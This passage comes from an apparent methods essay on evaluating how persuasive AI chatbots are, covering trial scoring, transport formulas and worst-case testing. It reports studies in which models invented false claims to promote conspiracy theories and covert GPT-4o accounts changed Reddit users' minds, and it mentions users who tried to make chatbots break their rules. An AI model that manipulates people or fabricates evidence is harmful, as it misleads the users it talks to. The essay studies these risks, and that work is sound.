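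So neither the midterms nor the engagement counts can rule out an effect. Tadepalli's supporters can reply that a very large effect should still have left some trace. Linch (2026) reasons in roughly this way in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. He places AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. He would place it higher based on the experiments alone, but he gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be achieving in the world.

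How much the silence tells us depends on the size of the effect in question. Consider someone who began with even odds between two possibilities: AI messages moved the national vote by five points, or they did nothing. She thinks that observers would have missed a five-point shift one time in ten, and that they would have seen no trace of a non-existent effect nine times in ten. Having seen no trace, she should put the chance of the large effect at

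(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

A half-point shift can decide a close election, but observers might miss it 85% of the time. For a shift that size, the same calculation gives 49%, so she has learned almost nothing.

The reply also assumes that somebody made a serious attempt. Only a few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters in 2026, so the lack of a swing may reflect the technology's limited use. Tadepalli could fairly answer that campaigns and intelligence agencies have strong incentives to use whatever works. But they may need more than one election to learn how to use chatbots effectively.

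At least one experiment suggests that AI can persuade people who had not volunteered for a study. Linch describes how Zurich researchers covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where the accounts did better at changing minds than about 98% of users. But visitors to that forum post their opinions and invite others to dispute them, so the researchers had no trouble getting attention.

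### Scoring a trial with PRECIS-2

Medical researchers use a tool called PRECIS-2, which Kirsty Loudon and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2015, to describe how close a trial comes to ordinary use. The research team scores its design in nine domains, from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), and plots the scores on a wheel. In most domains, the score depends on how closely the trial resembles patients' ordinary care. For a chatbot, the equivalent of ordinary care is the product as users would encounter it after release.

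The table below applies the tool to two tests of a fundraising chatbot. The first is the Save the Children experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which is typical of paid-panel studies except that its outcome is money rather than a rating. The second is a hypothetical trial at a payments app that plans to let a charity's chatbot message its customers. Someone at the company worries that the chatbot will press people into gifts they can't afford, so the company turns it on for a random half of its accounts and for the rest three months later.

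| Domain, and what it means for a chatbot | Paid-panel experiment | Trial in the payments app |
|---|---|---|
| **Eligibility:** are participants like the eventual users? | 2. Survey-takers who opted in, with nobody who avoids such studies | 4. Nearly all adult customers, but an ethics board excludes those in financial difficulty |
| **Recruitment:** how much extra effort goes into finding them? | 1. An invitation to a paid study | 4. The message arrives as it would after launch, but customers first get a notice about the trial and can opt out |
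| **Setting:** does it happen where people would use the product? | 2. Online, but on a platform built for research | 5. In the app itself |
| **Organisation:** are the staff, skills and resources the usual ones? | 3. A commercial model that a charity could also use, with a prompt based on earlier persuasion research | 4. The charity's usual set-up, plus staff who read worrying conversations every day |
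| **Flexibility of delivery:** can the chatbot and its operator behave as they normally would? | 2. One cause, one persuasion strategy and one conversation | 5. The chatbot answers whatever people ask, and the charity may revise its prompt |
| **Flexibility of adherence:** can people ignore it? | 1. The conversation is part of the paid task | 5. Nobody gets more reminders than usual |
| **Follow-up:** how much extra measurement is there? | 1. Questions before the chat, a long set of ratings and a later survey | 5. Existing payment records only |
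| **Primary outcome:** does it matter to the people in the trial? | 3. Real money, but at most £1 that they have just received | 4. Gifts of their own money over three months, minus refunds, although some people may regret a gift and never reclaim it |
| **Primary analysis:** does everyone count? | 2. Only people who had a conversation and reached the donation question | 5. Every account as assigned, opened or not |

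Other people could reasonably set several of these scores a point higher or lower. The outcome score for the panel experiment is fairly generous, given Linch's objection that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations.

Averaging the scores would be a mistake. The payments-app trial totals 41 out of 45. A trial that scored 5 in eight domains but forced everyone to talk to the chatbot would also total 41, and it would miss what Simon and Tadepalli care about. For persuasive AI, adherence probably deserves the closest attention, followed by recruitment and analysis, because these three determine whether people who would ignore the chatbot count in the result.

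A score of 5 doesn't guarantee quality either. A team that wants to know whether facts or flattery persuades people should keep the chatbot's instructions the same throughout the trial and accept a low score for delivery. Freedom in delivery can also be a problem in the payments app, because if the charity rewrites its prompt in week five, the result will combine the effects of two chatbots. To tell a weak appeal from an unread one, the company would have to log who opened the messages, which it can do without changing anything for the customer.

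The ethics board's exclusion is more of a problem because it would keep all customers in financial difficulty out of the trial, and they are the people the worried employee had in mind. A field trial can miss the users most at risk, as a panel can, though for a different reason.

### A trial with electricity meters

One real trial falls between the two columns. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could get students at Tsinghua University in Beijing to use less electricity and hot water. The chatbot appeared as an ordinary contact in the messaging app WeChat and sent each student a weekly nudge, a prompt meant to change behaviour without removing any options. After four weeks of baseline measurement, the researchers randomly assigned 233 students to three groups for five weeks, ending in January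 2025.

| Students | Weekly message | Electricity saved | Hot water saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | A link to a text report on their own consumption, which opened with a personal code | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| 78 | The same report as an image in the chat | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| 78 | The image, plus AI-written suggestions tailored to the student | 32.4% | 14.1% |

The savings are relative to average baseline consumption. The second and third groups differed only in the tailored content, so comparing them separates the effect of the AI's suggestions from the effect of a more convenient format. Students who received the suggestions used 0.49 kWh less per room per day than those who received the image alone (p = 0.023), and 0.56 kWh less than those who received the text report (p = 0.014). The second p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0 kWh for the saving over the text report, so the true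 saving could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate.

Most of the gap in electricity use opened within two weeks and then held steady. The hot-water result is much weaker. The difference between the AI suggestions and the text report could be due to chance (p = 0.087), and the suggestions barely improved on the image (p = 0.627). Li and colleagues suggest that switching off a light is almost no trouble for a student, whereas a shorter shower in winter is unpleasant.

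The students were free to ignore the chatbot, and many did. About 70% of the group with AI suggestions opened at least one report and sent at least one reply, compared with 57% and 58% in the other groups. Li and colleagues kept students who ignored the messages but excluded anyone with more than 40% of daily readings missing or invalid. This left 169 of the 233 students in the electricity analysis and 166 in the hot water analysis. Exclusion rates were similar across the groups, and the electricity result held up in a check for selective dropout. Still, losing more than a quarter of the sample is a lot for a trial meant to count everyone.

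The study measured the outcome with meter readings and shower bills rather than opinions, but the students copied the figures into the chat themselves every day. Errors seem to have been rare. A weekly cross-check flagged fewer than 1% of the electricity readings it could compare, and entries in a pilot study did not differ systematically from screenshots. Daily reporting is a bigger problem because it also reminds students to save energy. All three groups reported daily, so reporting alone cannot explain the differences between them, but it may have made the students more responsive to the suggestions than people who never look at a meter.

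The trial would score high on PRECIS-2 for setting and outcome, but low for follow-up, because of the daily reports, and for recruitment, because the students volunteered for pay and some joined through friends. A researcher also screened every AI suggestion before it was sent, which a company with a million users could not do.

The trial had no group without messages, so it cannot show how much the chatbot reduced consumption compared with sending none. Consumption fell in all three groups, but the weather and the end of term could have contributed. Li and colleagues also tested the suggestions as a package, so the benefit may have come from the tailoring, the weekly updating or more interesting messages. Their sample came from one university in one winter. The predicted effects were larger for students who already cared more about the environment and had more to spend, so it is risky to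 assume the same savings in a city of reluctant households.

The trial also gives a figure for what Cochrane called efficiency. Five weeks of tailored messages cost about $8 per student at the prices of the time and saved about $2 of electricity and water.

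## The case for adjusting lab results to the real user population

Li and colleagues ran their electricity trial at one university in one winter, but it suggested that students who already cared about the environment responded most. A city that knew what share of its residents already cared about the environment might use the students' results to estimate its own savings without a new trial. Transportability refers to the conditions under which researchers can use an effect measured in one population to compute the effect in another. For a persuasive model, they would measure in the laboratory how much it persuades different kinds of people, find out how common each kind is among its users, and recompute the average effect.

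A lab experiment that measures a chatbot's effect on each kind of person can inform many decisions. A field trial covers only the people who use the product during the trial, so its result may no longer hold if the developer later moves the chatbot from a health website to a games app. With the lab results, the developer only has to survey the new users and recalculate the average effect. The developer can also do this calculation before release, without testing a possibly manipulative model on the public.

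Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, observe that people mostly judge informally whether a trial applies to a new group, and that nobody can check how well such judgements work. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, attribute this partly to scholarly caution. Listing reasons why a result might not apply elsewhere looks prudent, while stating the assumptions under which it would apply invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". In a transport calculation, researchers state these assumptions explicitly, so critics can challenge them.

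### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim, both computer scientists, imagine someone who wants to apply the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. They draw a selection diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect and a square labelled S points at anything that may work differently in the two cities. In this example, treatment and age both have arrows to the outcome, and a single square points at age.

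The places without a square carry the assumptions. No square points at the outcome, which means that 60-year-olds in New York would respond to the treatment as 60-year-olds in Los Angeles do. If that is true, the result for New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

- The letters stand for the outcome (y), the treatment (x) and the age group (z). A star marks New York, and a P without a star refers to Los Angeles.
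- The term do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment to x, as in a randomised trial, instead of letting people choose it.
- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y for people in age group z who get treatment x. The Los Angeles trial supplies it.
- P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in age group z, which a census supplies.
- The sign Σ_z means multiplying the two numbers for each age group and adding up the products.
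- P*(y | do(x)) is the answer, the probability of the outcome that a trial in New York would have found.

To get an effect, researchers use the formula once for the treatment and once for the control condition, and subtract.

For the moon-landing chatbot, the panel corresponds to Los Angeles and the user base to New York, and z might be trust in AI. Paid participants may say they changed their minds to please the researchers, which users have no reason to do. The diagram would then need a square pointing at the outcome, and the formula would fail no matter how carefully the researchers measured trust.

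Choosing which variable z to adjust for requires knowing why it differs between the populations. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language skills instead of age. Skills don't change the response to treatment, but they correlate with age, which does. If New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, adjusting for skills may help. If they are the same age but learned languages earlier, adjusting would make a correct result wrong. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so the researchers couldn't tell from the data alone whether to adjust. Adjusting for time spent with chatbots could mislead evaluators in the same way, because that time may be a fair sign of trust among ordinary users but a poor one among crowd workers who use AI to get through their tasks.

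The formula also fails if the treatment changes z. For example, a persuasive chatbot may keep people talking, which would make conversation length partly a result of the treatment. In that case, the formula can't adjust for a difference in length, such as participants exchanging seven messages and users only two. Pearl and Bareinboim give other formulas for such cases, but these formulas require information on how z responds to treatment in the new population. For conversation length, that would mean observing the users themselves.

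### Three ways to compute the answer

Suppose the chatbot moves trusting people 8 points towards the truth and distrustful people 2 points.

| | Trusting | Distrustful | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the conversation | 8 points | 2 points | |
| Share of the panel | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 |
| Share of the user base | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 |

The panel's average is over 60% too high for the user base, although the laboratory measured both groups correctly. Both averages cover only people who have the conversation, so an evaluator would still have to adjust for users who never start one.

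With two groups, the calculation can be done by hand. A real evaluator might record age, politics, prior belief and trust. These traits would combine in more ways than the panel has members, so the evaluator would need a statistical model. Dahabreh and colleagues explain three methods for making the adjustment. Each requires the traits, assigned condition and outcome of every participant, but only the traits of a sample of users.

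Outcome modelling predicts each user's final belief with and without the chatbot. Researchers fit one equation that predicts final belief from traits among participants who talked to the chatbot, and another for the control group. They put each user's traits into both equations, subtract the control prediction from the chatbot prediction, and average the differences over all users. Here the difference would be 8 points for a trusting user and 2 for a distrustful one, so the average, weighted by the number of users of each type, is 3.8.

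Weighting changes how much each participant counts. Researchers pool the panel with an equally large sample of users and estimate the odds that a person with given traits comes from the panel. The odds are 7 to 3 for trusting people and 3 to 7 for distrustful people. Each participant's weight is the inverse of those odds, or 0.43 for trusting people and 2.33 for distrustful people. In a panel of 1,000, the 700 trusting members count as 300 people and the 300 distrustful members count as 700. The weighted difference between the chatbot and control groups is again 3.8 points. With many traits, researchers can estimate the odds by logistic regression, a standard way to predict which of two groups someone belongs to, as Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025) do in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures*.

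Weighting reduces precision. Because 300 people now account for 70% of the result, the panel of 1,000 is only about as informative as 570 equally weighted people. The loss can be much larger. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated trials with about 200 participants, in which people who would benefit more were also more likely to take part. Even with the more stable of two weighting formulas, the weighted estimates had about 15 times the variance of estimates from outcome modelling.

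The doubly robust method combines the two. Researchers start with the outcome model's average prediction for users, then add the weighted average of the errors that the model made on participants. In large samples, the answer is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right. Imagine an analyst who forgets about trust and predicts an effect of 6.2 points for everyone. Her prediction is 1.8 points too low for trusting participants and 4.2 too high for distrustful ones. With correct weights, the correction is

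0.3 × 1.8 − 0.7 × 4.2 = −2.4

and 6.2 − 2.4 gives 3.8. If her outcome model is right but her weights are wrong, there is no systematic error to correct, and she also gets 3.8. If she leaves trust out of both, the correction is zero and she is stuck at 6.2. (In practice, researchers correct the predictions for the chatbot and control groups separately, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.)

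Averaging odds ratios across groups, such as those that Akbulut and colleagues report, can give the wrong answer for the whole population. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people who sign a petition from 20% to 50% in one group, and from 50% to 80% in another group of the same size. The odds ratio is 4 in each group. For everyone together, the share rises from 35% to 65%, and the odds ratio is 3.4. Boughdiri and colleagues avoid this problem by transporting the result for each condition to the target population and then calculating the ratio.

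### What has to be true

These methods assume that a trusting user responds like a trusting participant. This holds only if researchers have measured every effect modifier (a trait that changes the size of the effect) that is more common in one population than in the other. They can ignore a trait that raises belief equally with and without the chatbot, because it cancels out when they subtract one condition from the other. Dahabreh and colleagues call the general form of this assumption "strong and untestable", so it has to rest on knowledge of the subject.

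The study must also include every relevant kind of user, a condition called overlap. The treatment must be the same in the study as in deployment, including the model, its instructions and the kind of conversation people have with it. This means there can be no Hawthorne effects, where people change their behaviour because they know researchers are watching. The outcome must be the same too. Reweighting the sample cannot turn a rating taken five minutes after a conversation into a measure of belief a month later.

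Before release, researchers can partly check the adjustment by using the control group to predict what users currently believe, then surveying a sample of users. If the prediction is 60 and the survey finds 75, participants and users differ in some way that the measured traits don't capture. A good match would suggest that the adjustment works for beliefs without the chatbot, but it wouldn't show whether users respond to the chatbot as participants do.

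The user data for the formula may also be hard to get. Product logs record what people type but not how much they trust AI, and the users who answer a survey may be those who trust it more. A new product has no users to survey, so its developer would have to use figures from a similar product or try several plausible mixes of users.

### Users who are missing from the panel

Now suppose that 10% of users are hostile, and that the panel has no such people. The other 90% are trusting and distrustful in the same proportions as before, so they contribute 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 points to the average. On a scale from 0 to 100, the hostile group's average change must be somewhere between 100 points away from the truth and 100 points towards it. The overall average is therefore between

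3.42 − 0.1 × 100 = −6.58 and 3.42 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.42

or about −6.6 to 13.4 points. The data can't even tell us whether the chatbot does good or harm on average. A panel of a million people would give the same range if none of them were hostile.

If a tenth of real users are hostile but the lab study had no hostile participants, statistical software may hide the problem by producing a precise-looking estimate anyway. An outcome model will predict results for hostile users by extending a trend from everyone else, while weighting will leave them out because the study has no hostile participants to weight. Both estimates rely on a guess about how hostile users would respond.

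Surveying the missing group can halve the range without anyone hostile having to talk to the chatbot. If a survey finds that hostile users average 80 on the moon-hoax scale without the chatbot, the chatbot can raise their average by at most 20 points or lower it by at most 80. The overall effect then lies between 1.4 and 11.4 points, so the average user moves towards the truth even if the chatbot makes every hostile user certain that the moon landing was a hoax.

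Recruiting some hostile users would help even more. With 200 of them, split evenly between chatbot and control, and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the effect on this group would extend about 5.5 points either side of the estimate. Since the group is a tenth of users, it would add only about half a point of uncertainty in each direction to the overall average. However, hostile people who accept an invitation to a study may be milder than those who would never accept one. Even a better estimate of how far the system moves users on average would not show what hostile users do to the system.

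### Traits nobody measured

Overlap can hold while the calculation still goes wrong, because a trait that nobody recorded may be more common among users. Suppose that lonely people who trust AI move by 14 points and other trusting people by 6. If a quarter of trusting participants are lonely, the trusting group's average in the panel is 8, as before. If half of trusting users are lonely, their average is 10, and the true effect across the user base is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points, not 3.8. The error is the product of three numbers:

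0.3 (trusting share of users) × 8 (extra effect of loneliness) × 0.25 (difference in how common it is) = 0.6

Evaluators who have never measured loneliness can still use this calculation to find how strong the effect of an unmeasured trait would have to be to change their decision. For the users' true average to equal the panel's 6.2, the error would have to be 2.4 points. With the same difference in how common loneliness is, an error that large would require lonely trusting people to move 32 points further than other trusting people. An expert on companionship chatbots can then judge whether that is plausible.

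More formal methods also give a range instead of a single answer. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where no exact transport formula exists, or where nobody has data from the new population, as before a product launch. The method gives an interval that contains the true effect as long as the two populations differ by no more than a stated amount. The intervals contained the true value in tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset. For a chatbot, someone would still have to decide how much its users could differ from the study participants.

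### People, treatments, outcomes and contexts

Egami and Hartman divide external validity into four dimensions: people (X), treatments (T), outcomes (Y) and contexts (C). So far, the moon chatbot's experiment and its deployment have differed only in the people. The treatment could also differ, if users get a newer model or leave after one message. The outcome differs if the panel rates a statement but the developer cares whether people share hoax videos. The context differs if the experiment takes place in a quiet month and the launch coincides with a new moon mission that fills the news.

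Reweighting corrects only for differences between the participants and the real users as people. If a panel is more trusting than the user base, the analyst can give more weight to the distrustful people already in it. But if every participant was paid to talk to the old model and rated a statement during the quiet month, the data include nobody with the real users' treatment, outcome or context.

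*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that instructing a model to argue with information produced relatively larger effects on attitudes but not on behaviour. An evaluator who adjusted the attitude results perfectly to a new population could therefore still pick the wrong instruction as the most dangerous.

Better experiments can account for some of these differences. Researchers might let a random half of participants leave whenever they like without losing pay, or run the same trial before and during a campaign. They would then have data on both conditions and could use the one that resembles the launch.

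### Similar samples and different countries

If a chatbot moved everyone by the same amount, the mix of people would not matter, and transport methods would be unnecessary. In US survey experiments, treatments often do move people by similar amounts. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) analysed 27 pairs of experiments with 101,745 responses. Each pair had an original study with a nationally representative sample and a repeat on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-working platform. Earlier work had found similar average effects in the two kinds of sample.

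Coppock and colleagues checked whether the two samples' effects also matched within 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. The effects differed significantly in only 59 of 393 comparisons (15%), and the two samples never gave clear effects in opposite directions. The main reason seems to be that effects hardly varied between groups. On this evidence, it would be unusual for an effect to be 8 points in one group and 2 in another, such as men and women.

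This is reassuring for anyone who relies on a paid panel, but it covers a narrow range of conditions. All the participants were Americans answering online surveys, and the treatment, outcome and setting were the same within each pair. The groups were also fairly crudely defined and often small. The effects of conversations with AI may depend more on traits that Coppock and colleagues did not examine, such as prior belief. In Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive set-up, people who initially disagreed moved much further than the average participant.

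Results from other studies generalize less well. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used 680 studies from 65 sites, where laboratories had repeated the same social science experiments as closely as they could. They took the data from one site, adjusted for traits such as age, gender, education, income and politics, and predicted the result at another site. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. Adjustment sometimes made the intervals less reliable than no adjustment, because it understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which the mix of people explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

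The two sets of results are compatible. Demographic groups in Coppock and colleagues' data responded similarly, and adjusting for demographic traits did little to close the gaps between Jin and colleagues' sites. So matching a panel to a chatbot's users by age and education will probably help very little. Asking about trust in AI and prior belief might help more, but few developers will know these things about their users.

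Jin and colleagues found that where two sites differed more in measured demographic traits, similar people at those sites also tended to respond more differently. In standardised units, this difference in response was usually no larger than the difference in measured traits. Researchers could therefore use the measured difference to set a plausible limit on the error from unmeasured traits. But Jin and colleagues restrict the pattern to projects whose sites differ by accident, and they warn that it may not hold when the recruitment strategy changes. Going from a paid panel to the public is such a change, so the limit may be too low for chatbots.

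Differences between countries are harder to adjust for, because a British panel has no members living under Indian conditions, however many people of the right age and education it contains. In Jin and colleagues' data, American sites tended to differ more from foreign sites than from each other. Akbulut and colleagues found that Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones, and they note that earlier research on AI persuasion had mostly used samples from the US and the UK.

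Trials in several countries give limited help in predicting an effect elsewhere. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) consider how to predict the effect of small loans in Bosnia and Herzegovina from experiments in six other countries. Interest rates, loan sizes and promotion differ between countries. Their analysis includes nine terms for such features, but six countries provide at most five independent comparisons. More borrowers in each country would make each result more precise but would not add a comparison.

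Suppose, for example, that the moon chatbot has an effect of 4 points in a country with neither an election campaign nor a space programme, and 5.2 points in a country with both. The two features together add 1.2 points, but we can't tell how much each one adds. In a country with only an election campaign, the effect could be almost anything, because a large increase from the campaign might be offsetting a large decrease from the space programme. If we assume that neither feature can change the effect by more than 1 point, the effect there must be between 4.2 and 5 points. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range, so that readers can see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

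### Transport methods in use

Dahabreh and colleagues tried the adjustment methods on a trial of heart surgery that recorded the traits of eligible patients who refused to take part. Among participants, surgery lowered the estimated risk of death within ten years by 3.0 percentage points compared with medicine alone (95% interval from a fall of 8.7 to a rise of 2.7). For the patients who refused, the adjusted estimates ranged from a fall of 1.3 to a fall of 1.9 points, also with wide intervals. The adjustment made little difference because the two groups had similar traits. A persuasion study could copy this design by asking everyone who sees the invitation a few questions, including those who then decline.

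Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, tested transportability methods on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. In each of 50 runs, they created 1,000 simulated software engineers and placed about 175 of them in an experiment on whether AI helps people find defects in code. Inexperienced engineers were more likely to take part and benefited more from the AI. The true average effect was 16.7.

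A simple comparison of the two experimental groups greatly overestimated the effect. A regression that allowed the effect to change with experience was closer but still too high. For both weighting and outcome modelling, the middle half of the 50 estimates included the true value, but the weighted estimates varied much more from run to run than the outcome-model estimates. Frattini and colleagues attribute the regression's error to fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. But their outcome models also used straight lines, so those models more likely succeeded because they averaged predictions over the experience levels of the wider population.

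The simulation was an easy test because experience was the only effect modifier, and the researchers measured it without error and knew how common each level was. It shows that the estimators work when their assumptions hold, but real engineers could differ in ways that nobody thought to record. Frattini and colleagues suggest that researchers who already have plenty of students should spend their remaining effort recruiting a few senior engineers. Likewise, an evaluator of persuasive AI with 1,000 trusting participants would gain more from adding 50 distrustful ones than another 1,000 trusting ones.

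Few researchers use these methods even in medicine, according to Frattini and colleagues, and no published evaluation of a persuasive model appears to have used them to estimate an effect on real users. Chen and colleagues came closest when they adjusted an older estimate for a video advertisement to fit their own participants, but both groups were survey samples. The main obstacle is the lack of a survey that asks an assistant's users the same questions about trust and prior belief that participants answer before an experiment. Evaluators can already recruit enough participants, since Hackenburg and colleagues alone had nearly 77,000.

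## The case for testing against hostile users first

Even a perfect survey of an assistant's users would describe only how they behaved before the release. Most people don't change how they talk to a chatbot because its developer has tested it, but people who want to misuse it do. If the developer trains the model to refuse one approach, they try another, and they can post whatever works online for others to copy. The transport formula requires the share of each kind of user in the population, but for hostile users that share depends partly on which weaknesses the evaluators have already found and fixed, so there is no fixed population to sample from.

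Another reason to start with the worst cases is that a small share of conversations may account for most of the harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and health. Users gave the problematic conversations a thumbs-up more often than others, so a developer who tracked average satisfaction would have missed them.

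Most of these users were probably vulnerable rather than hostile. The software also rated only the potential for harm, since Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't observe what users did next. But evaluators face the same difficulty with both groups, because a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would probably include at most one severe case, which would barely change the average.

### Average-case and worst-case criteria

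Evaluators using an average-case criterion approve a system if its average effect on users is acceptable, while those using a worst-case criterion approve it only if the harm stays acceptable even with the worst user or the worst instructions they can find.

Suppose a new version of the moon-landing chatbot moves users 9 points towards the truth, while the old one moved them 8. One user in 1,000 gets the new version to write posts promoting the hoax. His posts reach 5,000 readers, who each move 2 points the wrong way. For every 1,000 users, the chatbot then moves users a total of about 9,000 points towards the truth and readers a total of 10,000 points away from it. The new version would still look better in a trial that sampled only users. Researchers could in principle include the readers in the average, but they would have to know who the readers were.

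Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define several measures of this kind of risk. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. From these probabilities they calculate:

- **Worst-query risk:** the highest probability among all the queries that users send.
- **Behaviour frequency:** the share of queries whose probability is above a chosen threshold.
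- **Aggregate risk:** the probability of at least one harmful answer if users send each query once.

If a model receives a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is one in a million, and the behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above that. Yet the aggregate risk is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. If a single answer could cause a disaster, evaluators should limit the aggregate risk. The worst-query risk is more informative for a propaganda campaign, because someone running one needs usable text all day and has no use for a query that works one time in a million.

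A worst-case criterion, taken literally, might block every release, because with enough effort someone could probably get almost any capable model to write propaganda. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much skill, time and money their imagined adversary has, and ask what he could do without the model. Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI leaves out the open models he can already run on his own computer.

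### An experiment with users who posted toxic comments

Paid panels probably include few hostile people, so Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, looked for them on Reddit. They approached the moderators of 58 communities, and seven, with between 464,000 and 37 million members each, agreed to take part. Unlike the researchers in the covert Zurich study, they asked users for consent.

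Users qualified if moderators or their automated tools had removed one of their comments and a separate classifier had rated it as toxic. A bot invited 7,393 of these users to an unpaid conversation about their online behaviour, and 893 (12%) agreed. The researchers then randomly assigned those who agreed to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, or to a control group that had no conversation. The comparison is fair because everyone in both groups was willing to talk. But the results don't cover the 88% who ignored or declined the invitation, and these may include the most hostile users.

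In the first wave, one chatbot had no particular style, one told stories about the harm that toxic comments do, and one appealed to the community's norms. Many users defended their comments or found the chatbots condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and stopped asking about specific comments.

| | Wave 1 (August to December 2023) | Wave 2 (December 2023 to April 2024) |
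|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's first question | Why the user wrote the removed comment | What makes online conversations productive, or whether the user had ever behaved badly online |
| Users who accepted the invitation | 396 of 1,995 (20%) | 497 of 5,398 (9%) |
| Assigned to a chatbot / control | 305 / 91 | 248 / 249 |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

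Foote and colleagues report 553 conversations, but their percentages exclude people who never answered the chatbot's first question. Over both waves, 21% of conversations contained some hostility, such as swearing at the chatbot, dismissing it or trying to make it break its rules. The chatbots stayed calm, and the trolls tended to get bored and leave. Another 21% contained some self-reflection, although a few of these users said only that they enjoyed being nasty. Others admitted fault, asked for advice or thanked the chatbot. The second wave went better, but the new chatbots may not be the only reason, because the milder invitation attracted a much smaller share of users, who may have been easier to talk to.

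The conversations had no detectable effect on behaviour. The researchers compared each user's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after. Users assigned to a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group in the average toxicity of their comments, the share that were toxic or how much they posted. They were about as likely as the control group to have another comment removed and, in the second wave, to be suspended from Reddit.

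These estimates can't rule out a modest benefit. In the second wave, the chance of another removal was 0.2 percentage points higher with a chatbot than without, and the 95% interval ran from 8.0 points lower to 8.5 points higher.

Foote and colleagues suggest several reasons why good conversations did not lead to better conduct. Users may have expressed regret to look good, or meant it but failed to follow through. Many already knew that their behaviour was wrong, so making them aware of it could not have helped much. Some users may also have improved while others got worse, but this is less likely because neither hostility nor reflection in a conversation predicted how a user's behaviour changed.

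Foote and colleagues seem to favour the explanation that the users who reflected had little room to improve because they had rarely posted toxic comments. Users with a more toxic history did have more hostile conversations, which supports this explanation, but the link was weak. History and the other recorded traits together explained only about 5% of the variation in hostility.

If this explanation is right, the best conversations were with the people who least needed them, and an evaluator who judged the chatbot by its transcripts would have been too optimistic about the users who cause most of the trouble. Still, hostility may not explain the result. The experiment also differed from most laboratory studies in its setting and in measuring behaviour instead of beliefs, and its models are now several generations old.

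### The same model with a different operator

In the Reddit experiment, the operator meant well but some of the users did not. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse case, in which an operator uses a model to mislead, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against that theory. Except where noted in the table, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

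| Model | Change in belief when promoting (points) | Change in belief when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
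| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, and its standard safeguards made almost no difference. But large changes of mind were more common with debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of the group that heard arguments for the theory.

If half of the operators of standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories and half debunked them, the average user's belief would fall by half a point. An evaluator who looked only at that average would conclude that the model hardly affects anyone. Participants could not know which kind of operator they had, and in the first two experiments they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it. An evaluation therefore has to state what the operator wants. Even the milder condition in Akbulut and colleagues'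 experiments gave the model a hidden goal, so it did not test an operator who only wanted to inform people.

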